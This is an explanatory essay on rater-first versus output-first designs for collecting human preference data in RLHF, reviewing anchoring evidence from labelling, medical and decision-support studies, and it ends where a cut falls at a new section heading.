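# Collecting raters' own judgments before they see model outputs

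## What a comparison of model answers can hide

Companies that build AI assistants pay people, called raters, to judge the assistants' answers, and they train later versions on those judgments. In the usual task, called a preference comparison, a rater reads a prompt and two or more candidate answers, nearly always written by a model, and says which is best. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer raters would prefer. They then adjust the assistant until its answers score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

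This arrangement is output-first, because the rater sees model output before recording any judgment. In a rater-first design, the rater begins by recording a verdict, a full answer, or a list of considerations, meaning the reasons or facts that a good answer must take into account. The rater then sees the model's answers, a step called the reveal. The first judgment is what the rater records before the reveal, and the final judgment is what the rater records after it. A related design keeps the ordinary comparison but includes answers written by people among the candidates.

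The case for collecting raters' own judgments first rests on anchoring, in which something seen first influences a later judgment more than it gives reason to. A rater who changes her mind because she finds a good argument in a candidate has learned something, and that should not be prevented. Anchoring is the part of the change that the argument does not justify. When raters see the outputs first, the record contains only their final judgments, so there is no way to separate anchoring from learning.

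### How choices become scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on RLHF, sets it out in a form that simplifies to

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A and B are two candidate answers to the same prompt, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are their reward model scores. The fraction converts the gap between the scores into the probability that a rater picks A. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 88% when A leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded picks as likely as possible.

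The predicted probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. According to Oakland University's *Reward Model Training Demo*, a toy example, adding the same constant to every response's score would leave every preference probability unchanged. In the demo, a score is a weighted sum of features, such as *r* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂. If both candidates have the same value of *f*₂, the second term cancels, and the comparison gives no information about *w*₂, whichever response the rater prefers. Another pair may differ in *f*₂ and provide that information, but if the model that writes the candidates has the same habit on every prompt, no pair will differ in that feature.

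Lambert points out in the textbook chapter *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives shown, not correct in any global sense. Lambert does not treat this as a defect. Telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, and a model can learn from a well-labelled pair even when both answers are wrong. This is an argument for showing raters the outputs first, and any protocol that collects their own judgments first gives up some of the saved effort.

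### The daughter's question

The running example is a moral prompt. A man with dementia asks every day where his late wife is. His daughter asks an AI assistant whether she should keep telling him that her mother has died.

Suppose the model offers two candidates, invented here for illustration.

> **Candidate A.** He has a right to know. Tell him gently each time that she has died, keep it short, and stay with him while he takes it in.
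>
> **Candidate B.** You don't need to keep telling him. Say that she is out and will be back later, then turn to something he enjoys.

Both answers treat his question as a request for a fact and reduce the daughter's decision to supplying or withholding it, even though they look like opposites and a rater could argue for either. A rater with some experience of dementia might have rejected that framing before reading either answer. The Alzheimer's Society, a British charity, explains in *Difficult questions and telling the truth to a person with dementia* that someone who asks for a dead partner may have an unmet need, such as the sense of security the partner once gave. It suggests asking whether he misses her, getting out the photographs, and letting him talk. It also warns that he may feel the shock of grief again each time he hears the news. The charity's page *Is it okay to lie to someone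 with dementia?* describes a spectrum from telling the whole truth, through looking for another meaning in the question, distracting and going along, to lying. Candidate A is at one end and candidate B is near the other, so comparing them leaves out most of the options in between.

When a rater picks B because it seems kinder, the data records only that B beat A. The reward model learns to favour the comforting untruth over repeating the painful truth, and it learns nothing about asking him what he misses. A good current model might well mention the unmet need, but the answers would then share an assumption that is harder to spot, for instance that the daughter should settle this alone.

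### Pull, menu and considerations

Model candidates can shape a rater's judgment in three ways, and the remedies differ.

The most familiar effect is that a model's answer can pull raters toward its verdict. A rater who thought the daughter should stop may drift toward "tell him each time" after reading a confident answer to that effect. When two candidates disagree, as here, the pulls may partly cancel across raters, but they would not if both recommended the lie. The evidence conflicts on whether a bare verdict is enough to move people on moral questions. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people read the chatbot's advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five, and it moved them whether or not it came with an argument. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), bare AI answers had little influence, while answers with reasoning produced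 about as much conformity as pressure from other people. The participants who saw reasoning may, however, simply have been persuaded by it. Candidates in a preference comparison almost always give reasons, so a designer can seldom separate the verdict's influence from the argument's using data from raters who saw the outputs first.

Raters also cannot choose an answer that nobody generated. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares this to offering someone an apple or a banana when they want a mamey. The paper's measurements suggest that the answer people want is often missing. The researchers showed 15,000 people in five countries everyday prompts with answers hand-picked to express different values, then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely. People's choices varied widely, both within and between countries. The models' English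 answers clustered around secular values and self-expression and matched only 41% of the human preference scores. In sets of four answers sampled from one model in the standard way, an answer that leaned toward traditional values appeared 15% of the time on average, and one that leaned toward survival values, meaning economic and physical security, appeared 30% of the time. One of the paper's examples is close to the daughter's case: a grieving user would want an answer that speaks to their faith, but the model offers only secular comfort.

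Researchers disagree about how similar model answers are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reexamines a well-known claim that models converge on the same few ideas, and finds that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas already passed the similarity threshold used to support that claim. Answers to the same prompt resemble each other partly because they address the same question. This criticism does not apply directly to the results of Zhang and colleagues, who sorted answers by the values expressed rather than by textual similarity, though they relied on another model to sort them. Prompting also helps, according to both papers. When Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four answers at once, representing diverse values, coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and of survival values from 30% to 53%. This costs much less than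 asking raters to write, so it makes sense to try it first if a team's only concern is a narrow range of answers.

Some rating forms let raters decline to choose between the answers. The form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) has a "Both bad / cannot judge" button beside the options for A, B and a tie. Other forms make raters favor one answer, such as an early eight-point scale at Anthropic that Lambert describes, which had no midpoint. The button is useful, but it records only that the rater wanted something else, and the basic Bradley-Terry formula does not handle votes without a winner. Collecting the rater's own judgment first would at least record what they wanted, although it would not by itself add that answer to the comparison.

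Raters can also take their sense of which considerations matter from the candidates, which is harder to notice. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they acted wrongly, and compared the reasons in the forum's replies with those in model answers. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of all value mentions in the models' reasons, but only 35.2% in people's. Nine of the ten were the same on both lists, so the main difference was that the models' reasons concentrated much more on common values. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Some of the gap must come from comparing thousands of commenters with a handful of models, but the candidates a rater sees also come from a handful of models.

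Candidate A is based on the father's autonomy and candidate B on his well-being, which rank first and third on the models' list. A rater who starts from these two answers will probably weigh autonomy against well-being. The rater has to think of other considerations unprompted, such as what the daughter can bear or what the marriage meant to the father.

There is also some evidence that suggested considerations can widen a judgment as well as narrow it. Choi (2026), in *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making*, gave 29 people a dilemma about a company hiding a product defect. Those who had to consult an AI tool raised 2.30 kinds of perspective on average, against 0.87 for those who could not use one. They did not raise significantly more arguments against their own position. The study was tiny and used one dilemma, and Choi recruited each group separately, so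 the groups may have differed from the start. Raters working alone may not produce a rich list of considerations either, since the people without AI were explicitly told to consider several perspectives and on average named fewer than one that the coders could count.

### What the raters are for

The value of raters' independence depends on why a developer asks them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may give evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to settle a question because of whom they represent.

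Raters' independence matters little for extension. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Its makers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences as researchers, and they counted it against applicants for rating work if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. If a candidate answer sways such a rater, the designers can compare the label with their own and overrule it. A first judgment might show whether the rater has understood the instructions, but so would a short test.

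Evidence is different, because it is stronger when raters make separate mistakes. If 101 raters are each right 60% of the time about some matter of fact, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If one persuasive answer misleads them all together, the majority does no better than a single rater. When the evidence is about what a community thinks, the developer wants to know the spread of opinion, and showing all the raters the same two answers may narrow that spread.

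Coyne's claim about authority is stronger. Coyne argues that choosing raters who agree with the designers, training them on worked examples and overruling them when they stray all suppress "the independence that is the precondition for authority". Coyne does not mention showing raters model candidates, but the same reasoning seems to apply. Coyne likens raters in this role to a small legislature, and a legislature that may only choose between two bills from the same ministry has lost much of its power. The analogy has limits, though. Juries hear the lawyers before they reach a verdict, and their verdicts are still accepted as legitimate. Seeing the candidates may be harmless if raters can also reject both and say what they would have wanted.

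The daughter's question mixes these roles. Whether repeated telling makes her father worse is a factual question that needs evidence from people who have seen it. Whether she may lie to him is closer to the questions Coyne's criterion picks out, on which reasonable people persistently disagree and which no independent standard settles. Kato, Nakazawa and colleagues (2023), in *Disclosure of Spousal Death to Patients with Dementia*, surveyed 508 care managers in Japan about the first telling, when the death is recent. About 83% favoured disclosure, but about 44% of those in favour who had faced the situation had disclosed in half of their cases or fewer. Casey, Lynch and colleagues (2020), in *To Lie or Not to Lie*, held focus groups with 14 people with memory problems and 18 carers. Everyone rejected deliberate lying with intent to deceive, but participants accepted a "white lie" in certain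 circumstances. Coyne recommends splitting such a task into its parts and running a separate process for each. If the daughter's question is split this way, the case for rater-first is strongest for the part about lying, provided the raters are there to represent the public and not the company.

### Preferences made up on the spot

This assumes that raters have a judgment that the candidate answers can distort. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that they always do. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and they call such answers non-attitudes. In other cases, people engage with the question but form a preference while answering, from whatever is salient at the time.

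Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in PRISM, a public collection of ratings of model answers. They found 683 pairs of near-duplicate items scored by the same rater, and in 136 pairs the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of these, the prompt, answer and model were all identical. They classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as errors such as not reading the answer, and one as a real but unsettled view. One rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer can be read as either balanced or evasive.

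The 44 cases were selected from inconsistent ratings, so the shares do not describe ratings in general. The sorting also depended partly on content, so a large swing in ratings on a greeting counted as a non-attitude almost by definition. Inattention could also explain the inconsistency, though Ghafouri and colleagues answer this in part by noting that it persists among raters who pass attention checks. A moral prompt like the daughter's would more likely fall among the constructed preferences, where the answer depends on which considerations come to mind. A first judgment could help in those cases, since the rater would form her preference from the prompt and her own experience before seeing the considerations in the candidate answers.

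Recording raters' own judgments first could also provide something to check their final judgments against. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 raters to explain their choices and on 200 occasions secretly showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They did not notice in 91% of cases. Poor memory for unfamiliar text explains some of this, because the page showed neither the original label nor the other answer. But the reasons raters give after a choice are evidently a poor guide to why they made it, and Wu recommends, among other remedies, that raters state their criteria before choosing.

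Asking raters for a judgment before they see the candidate answers does not give them an opinion if they have none, and it does not make their judgments stable. In PluriHarms, the second collection that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, raters scored how harmful a prompt was, with no model answer involved. On pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the ratings still differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. A protocol that collects first judgments therefore needs to let raters answer "no view" and to put some prompts to the same rater twice. If in March a rater tells the daughter to stop, and in May tells her to carry on, without having seen the candidate answers to her question either time, those answers did not cause the change.

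## How far raters move toward model output they see first

The clearest measurements of how far raters move toward model output come from text labelling, a simpler task than comparing answers. A model proposes labels for a passage, people check and correct them, and the corrected labels go into a dataset. Labelling is easy to study because researchers can give the same passages to other raters without the proposals and compare the two sets of labels.

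### Three ways of showing a suggestion

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment of this kind with 410 raters (350 according to the abstract of the published version). Their main material was 200 excerpts from small-group conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during COVID-19. Community workers had drawn up a list of 20 labels for these conversations, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Getting back to normal". Five raters read each excerpt and ticked every label that applied. People can reasonably disagree about which labels fit, and raters in an earlier trial run showed only low to medium agreement.

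Schroeder and colleagues had one group of raters work without suggestions and showed three other groups the labels that GPT-4 had picked for each excerpt. The first of these three saw a list headed "Suggested tags", the second saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", and the third saw the suggested options already highlighted in the form. The researchers counted how many of GPT-4's labels the raters had also chosen, using three thresholds for when a label counted as the group's choice.

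| Raters who must choose the label | Overlap without suggestions | Overlap with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. Telling raters that the tags came from AI did not stop them from moving toward the suggestions, since overlap at the usual threshold was above 80% in all three groups. Unanimous agreement was highest with the highlighted form, at 38% compared with 8%. When the team repeated the list version with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, overlap was lower but still 65% at the 3-of-5 threshold.

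The counting rule can magnify a change of this kind. Suppose each of the five raters decides independently and has a 45% chance of ticking any given label on the model's list. Three or more will tick it about 41% of the time. If each rater's chance rises to 70%, a majority will tick it about 84% of the time. A moderate pull on individuals can therefore change many majority verdicts, although this calculation does not reconstruct the experiment, because real labels differ in difficulty. Majorities on value-laden items change easily even without such a pull. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from their two datasets, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

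Some of this movement may not be anchoring. A rater with 20 labels to consider will overlook some, and a list is a useful reminder. The experiment had no answer key, so it measured how far raters moved but not whether their labels became less accurate. Still, the labels made with and without GPT-4's list would lead an analyst to different conclusions about that community, even though people approved both sets. Unassisted raters applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts, which made it the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination. Raters who saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19, which tied it for second place.

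The same shift makes the model look better. Researchers often score a labelling model with F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of the model's labels that the raters also gave, and recall *R*, the share of the raters' labels that the model also gave:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Averaged over the 20 labels, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against unassisted raters and 0.79 against raters who had seen its suggestions, although its labels were the same in both calculations. Llama's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79. On the label for trust and relationships with community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

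Raters took longer with suggestions. They averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without them, about 78 with either list and 66 with the highlighted form. But raters in the assisted groups also answered an extra question about each excerpt, on whether the suggestions were helpful and accurate. That question may explain the whole difference, and the suggestions may even have saved a little time on the rest of the task.

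Assisted raters became more confident in their answers and reported understanding the task better, but they failed the built-in comprehension checks about as often as other raters. The researchers had chosen those checks from items on which nearly all raters agreed in the trial run, so a project that relies on similar checks could easily miss raters' movement toward the model's output. A survey of raters' confidence would be misleading, because it would favour the setup that moved their answers most.

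### The pattern in smaller studies

In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had the same raters work in two rounds, whereas Schroeder and colleagues compared different people. In the first round, the raters labelled social media comments about the housing market without help, recording how concerned the writer was, what affected affordability, and what made the situation better or worse. In the second, they corrected labels that a model had assigned. Agreement was much higher in the second round, and the distribution of labels and the combinations in which they appeared changed significantly.

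The model's own labels did not shift similarly between rounds, so a difference in the comments is a less likely explanation. The order of the rounds is still a weakness, because raters had more practice by the time they saw the suggestions, and practice alone can raise agreement.

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) tested a task closer to the open-ended part of a rater's work. Four policy experts looked for the main topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two worked without help, listed 14 and 21 topics, and merged them into a list of 27. The other two started with 22 topics from GPT-4, spent most of their effort grouping or deleting them, added few of their own, and ended with a joint list of 12. All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which had no counterpart on the model's list. One of those five was policing and surveillance, which the experts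 defended firmly although it took up little of the interviews.

With two people in each group, the difference may just reflect who they were. But editing a list is different from making one, and showing raters candidate answers can lead them to edit those answers instead of coming up with their own.

In the second half of the study, each expert assigned the agreed topics to one transcript without help and to another with GPT-4's suggestions. Average agreement with the model, corrected for chance, was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. Agreement was higher with suggestions for all four experts, but the size of the difference varied widely. One expert's agreement was 0.60 without suggestions and 0.62 with them, while another's was 0.29 without and 0.84 with. The reported significance test treats every paragraph as separate evidence, so it overstates the strength of a result based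 on only four people.

These experts did work faster, at 225 words a minute compared with 96, excluding one expert delayed by interruptions. This conflicts with the New York result, but the experts had long transcripts and no extra question to answer, so both findings could be right for their own tasks.

Warning raters about anchoring may not prevent it. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), six analysts assigned topics to school improvement plans, sometimes with a model's suggestions and sometimes with both the suggestions and an explicit instruction to be sceptical because suggestions can anchor judgment. Agreement with the model averaged 55% without suggestions, 73% with suggestions alone, and 71% with suggestions and the warning. The warning therefore removed little of the gap, although a study this small cannot rule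 out a modest benefit.

In the same study, Akter and colleagues found no significant difference between the conditions in how often analysts used any of the 13 topics, and they concluded that anchoring need not change which topics people find. This is compatible with the study's other result, because an analyst can use "attendance" as often as before but attach it to the paragraphs that the model picked, which raises agreement and leaves the total unchanged. The test could also have missed real differences, since it included six people and 12 plans. Anchoring may matter less for a project that needs only overall totals than for one that trains on individual judgments, but totals also moved in the New York data.

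### Why higher agreement can mean less information

In the school study, chance-corrected agreement between analysts rose from 0.57 without suggestions to 0.71 with them. Project managers usually welcome agreement because it suggests that the instructions are clear and the labels reliable. But Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bias in the Loop* that agreement can overstate quality when several raters have seen the same suggestions. They cite earlier work in which errors were more systematic when people corrected a model's labels and more random when people worked alone. Averaging over more raters reduces only the random errors.

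The cost can be calculated. Suppose each of *n* raters gives a score that equals the right value plus an error. Let *s*² be the variance of one rater's error, and let *r* be the correlation between any two raters' errors. The sum of the errors has *n* variance terms, each equal to *s*², and *n*(*n* − 1) covariance terms, each equal to *rs*². Dividing the total by *n*² gives the variance of the mean:

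$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

The second term shrinks as the project adds raters, but the first stays at *s*²*r* however many it hires. Independent raters would have a variance of *s*²/*n*, so the number of independent raters that would do equally well is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

With five raters and *r* = 0.5, this comes to 5/3, or about 1.7. A hundred raters at the same correlation are equivalent to just under two independent raters. Even at *r* = 0.1, five raters are equivalent to only 3.6. If a single rater is typically off by 20 points on a 100-point scale, the average of five independent raters is typically off by about 9, and the average of five raters at *r* = 0.5 by about 15.

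None of these studies measured *r*, so 0.5 is only an illustration. A rise in agreement also doesn't prove that errors have become more correlated. If the suggestions are right more often than the raters are, they will increase agreement on the correct answer and improve the data. A team with an answer key can tell which has happened. Beck and colleagues had one for their task, copying emissions figures from tables in company reports, so they could count how often people accepted a wrong figure. A team can't check this way when raters judge whether the daughter may lie to her father, because that question has no answer key.

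The loss can be worse than the formula implies on questions like hers, because the formula counts every difference between raters as error, even when the developer wants to measure the spread of opinion. If raters with minority views move toward the two candidate answers after seeing them, agreement rises but the developer loses information about that spread.

### From suggested labels to pairs of candidates

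All of these experiments showed raters a proposed answer to the exact question they had to answer. In a preference comparison, the rater has to say which candidate is better, and neither candidate proposes an answer to that. She also cannot save effort by accepting a suggestion, as a labeller can, and two candidates that disagree may influence her in opposite directions. These differences suggest a weaker effect on the recorded choice. But candidates are longer than labels and include arguments, and they can change what a rater thinks the question is about. The jump from 40% to more than 80% is a reason to look for the problem in preference data, but it does not show how large the problem will be.

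The age of the models adds to the uncertainty, since GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 are well behind current systems. A current model would probably match unassisted raters more often, leaving them less room to move toward its output, but its mistakes would also be more plausible and harder to reject.

No published experiment appears to have directly measured how far candidate answers shift human raters' judgments in preference comparisons. The closest is Wu's experiment, in which raters compared pairs of model answers and had choices secretly swapped. In one case, a rater preferred an explanation that linked the name "morning star" to Venus and the devil. The next page displayed the rejected answer as the rater's choice, and the rater praised it as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet. The rater evidently drew those reasons from the text on the screen. Because the rater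 had already chosen by then, the experiment shows that answers can affect raters' explanations but doesn't measure their effect on the choices themselves.

Two other papers bear on the question less directly. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a judge ranks answers A and B alongside a third answer, C. The researchers then replace C with D and check whether the order of A and B reverses. The judges were language models, but the design would also suit human raters. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) concludes that human feedback reflects the interface as well as the underlying preference. Its participants compared sequences of actions, so the finding may not carry over to people comparing written advice.

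### Signs that a project is exposed

Without a direct measurement, a team has to judge its risk from the features of its project, most importantly whether the prompts have several defensible answers. In the New York data, GPT-4 matched unassisted raters well on excerpts about life after the pandemic, with a score of 0.81, and suggestions left that score unchanged. On health education and support, the score was 0.20 without suggestions and 0.76 with them. Raters can move furthest when their own judgments start far from the model's. Ghafouri and colleagues also expect preferences to be stable when one answer is clearly better than the other. A request for code that must pass a set of tests is fairly safe, unlike the daughter's question. For prompts in between, a team can ask several people to answer a small sample without seeing any output. If they disagree widely for reasons that all make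 sense, seeing the candidates first could influence raters.

Similar candidates increase the risk because they push raters in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues also found that training methods have difficulty learning people's differing preferences from existing datasets because the candidates in them are so alike. For the opening turn of each conversation in their own dataset, they had a model write three answers together, with instructions to make them different, and added one ordinary answer. A reviewer could read fifty of a project's pairs and count how often both answers give the same advice or leave out the same obvious consideration. This takes an afternoon and will probably reveal more than a textual similarity score.

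Inexperienced raters may be more easily swayed by model output, but the evidence is weak. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers may be especially open to suggestion and that people who know the subject may resist it better, but they did not test this. The four policy experts in the study by Choi and colleagues all moved toward the model despite extensive background in their field. Attitudes to AI may matter more. In a study of 2,784 people by Beck and colleagues, attitude to AI predicted performance better than any demographic factor, and people sceptical of AI caught more of its errors. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. The task had right answers, so it is uncertain whether sceptics also hold to their own views on moral prompts. A team could include a few questions about AI in the sign-up survey to compare sceptics with other raters, but hiring only sceptics would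 introduce a different skew.

The risk is most serious when a team uses the labels to score the same model whose output the raters saw. The error then favours that model, and a jump from 0.47 to 0.79 is large enough to change a decision about whether to release it. Showing raters output from a different company's model may only partly solve the problem. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more closely (0.62) than either did with unassisted raters, so labels that lean toward one are likely to favour the other.

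When a team trains on the labels, the usual accuracy check can also miss bad data. Wu reversed some of the recorded preferences before training reward models. Reversing 10% at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gap between the two answers changed the model's preference on 40% of test pairs, nearly as many as reversing half of all pairs at random (44%). Close pairs are also the ones where a slight bias toward model output could decide a rater's choice. Wu could detect some of the damage because the test pairs kept their original labels. In most projects, the same raters label both the training and test pairs after seeing model output, so a bias shared by both sets could leave the accuracy figure unchanged.

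## What committing first does in tasks with a known answer

Most of the labelling experiments had no answer key, but in studies of medical images, nutrition and fact-checking, researchers can score people's answers as right or wrong. Several of these studies also test the remedy by having some people record an answer before they see an AI's advice. Decision-support researchers developed this idea before 2025, with AI systems much weaker than today's. They found that people who answer first are better at resisting wrong advice, but often resist correct advice too.

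### Radiologists who answered before the AI

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 possible findings each one showed. An AI tool gave a confidence score for every finding and added a red flag when the score reached 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their answers before clicking a button to see the AI's output, and could then revise them.

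Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start matched it in their final answers on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who answered first. But the AI flagged only 11% of findings, so a radiologist who reported nothing would also have matched it 89% of the time. The flagged findings are therefore a better measure of the AI's influence. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 71% of these findings, compared with 65% for those who answered first.

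Comparing findings just above and just below the 60% cut-off gives a sharper test of the flag's effect. A finding that scores 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one that scores 59%, but only the first gets a flag. Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once reported 20% of the findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. Among those who answered first, the figures were 25% and 40%, a jump of 15 points. This second group hardly changed any answers after seeing the output, so most of their jump must come from differences between the findings themselves. The 13-point difference between the two jumps is therefore a better estimate of the flag's effect than the full 28 points.

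Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. The comparison is most reliable for findings on which experts seldom disagree. When the AI was right about these findings, radiologists who saw its answer from the start were correct 96% of the time, compared with 94% for those who answered first. When the AI was wrong, they were correct 62% of the time, compared with 66% for those who answered first. Across all findings, accuracy was 91% for radiologists who saw the AI's answer from the start, 90% for those who answered first, and 94% for the AI alone.

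The flags had little effect on critical findings, those that called for immediate care. Radiologists reported 67% of the flagged critical findings when they saw the AI's output at once and 65% when they answered first, compared with 76% and 65% for other flagged findings. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into critical findings. They made this comparison after seeing the results, and the study had 19 participants, so it is only tentative evidence.

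Answering first also changed when the radiologists wanted a colleague's opinion, although the overall rate was about 1% in both groups. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who saw the AI at once wanted a second opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who answered first. When both the radiologist and the AI thought a finding was present, those who saw the AI at once wanted one less often, 1% of the time compared with 3%. Radiologists who saw the AI at once were apparently more likely to treat disagreement with it as a reason to check. The rates varied greatly between individuals, and some never asked for a second opinion.

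### Less over-reliance or less agreement

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested committing first as one of three ways to make people think before they accept advice. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some workers saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for the advice.

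The main analysis pools these last three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another. When the AI was wrong, workers who saw its advice immediately removed the ingredient it named 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the pooled designs. The share who picked the correct ingredient was 8% with immediate advice and 27% under the pooled designs. Workers with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so the designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

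Over all questions, the share of correct picks was almost the same, at 56% with immediate advice and 57% with the pooled designs. However, the averages imply that on the three quarters of questions where the AI was right, correct picks fell from about 72% with immediate advice to 67% with the pooled designs.

A fall in over-reliance is therefore easy to misread. It may mean that people have become better at spotting wrong advice. It may also mean that they now accept less advice of every kind, in which case over-reliance falls and under-reliance rises together. Suppose the AI is right on a share *p* of cases. Let *g* be the accuracy that people gain by committing first when the AI is wrong, and *l* the accuracy they lose when it is right. Committing first improves accuracy overall only if

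$$(1-p)\,g > p\,l, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{g}{l} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If an AI is right 75% of the time, committing first raises overall accuracy only if the gain when the AI is wrong is more than three times the loss when it is right. In the meal experiment, the gain was nearly four times the loss (19 points against about 5), so overall accuracy barely rose. The radiologists gained 4 points and lost 2, but their AI was right 94% of the time, so the gain would have had to be about 16 times the loss. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, it would have to be more than 99 times the loss. The accuracy case for committing first therefore gets weaker as models improve, unless people can learn to reject only the wrong advice.

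### When seeing the AI at once works better

In two medical studies, showing the AI's answer from the start had a clearer advantage over showing it after readers had given their own diagnosis. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) reports both studies. In one, 12 radiologists read 240 knee scans, and in the other, 44 heart doctors and trainees read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs). The simulated AI was right on 80% of the knee scans and 70% of the ECGs. Each radiologist worked in both orders, on different scans, while the ECG readers were split into two groups, one for each order. For half of the knee scans, the AI also supplied a heat map of the areas behind its diagnosis.

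| Task and readers | Alone | Own answer first | AI at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans, less specialised | 77% | 84% | 81% |
| Knee scans, more specialised | 81% | 85% | 85% |
| Knee scans with heat map, less specialised | 77% | 73% | 83% |
| Knee scans with heat map, more specialised | 81% | 80% | 86% |
| ECGs, novices | 45% | 63% | 83% |
| ECGs, experts | 66% | 68% | 82% |

On average, readers in both studies did significantly better when they saw the AI's answer from the start. But for the knee scans, this advantage came from the cases with heat maps. Without heat maps, radiologists who answered first did as well or slightly better. The heat maps seem to have made people who had already answered more willing to accept wrong advice, so an argument or illustration shown with the AI's answer can undo some of the protection of answering first.

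The ECG result is harder to discount. Experts who answered first gained only 2 points from the AI, while experts who saw its advice immediately scored 82%, well above both the AI and unaided experts. Cabitza and colleagues balanced the two groups for expertise but could not confirm that they were equally skilled, because they had no unaided scores for the group that saw the advice immediately. They also deliberately showed correct advice on the first five ECGs, which may have led participants to trust the AI more than its accuracy over all 20 cases justified.

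*Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues, 2018) compared the same two arrangements for breast ultrasound. Three radiologists scored 500 cases alone and then scored each again after seeing the AI's assessment. At least four weeks later, they scored 450 of the cases with the AI's assessment beside the image from the start, an arrangement the paper calls independent reading. The study measured how likely a reader was to rate a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless lump, so guessing would score 0.5.

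The three readers scored 0.73 to 0.76 alone, 0.77 to 0.79 when they saw the AI's output after reading the image themselves, and 0.80 to 0.83 when they saw it with the image. The AI alone scored 0.86. Each reader's improvement over reading alone was significant only when the output came with the image. But the significance tests didn't compare the two arrangements with each other, and one reader scored almost the same in both (0.79 and 0.80). All three also did the sequential reading first, so familiarity with the cases may have raised their later scores.

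Earlier studies of software that points out suspicious areas had found little difference between the two arrangements. Barinov and colleagues suggest that this is because a reader doing detection can add the software's findings to the areas she has already marked, whereas a reader making a diagnosis may have to give up the opinion she has just recorded.

The results from lay participants are mixed as well. Fogliato and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which people predicted slightly better if they answered first, and another that found no difference. Cabitza and colleagues still recommend collecting first answers when a hospital introduces an AI tool and at regular intervals afterwards. Without a record of doctors' first answers, a hospital can't tell whether the tool is improving their diagnoses or eroding their skills. In the ECG study, readers changed about 3 diagnoses in 20 after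 seeing the AI, and just under half of those changes led to a mistake.

### Anchoring on one's own first answer

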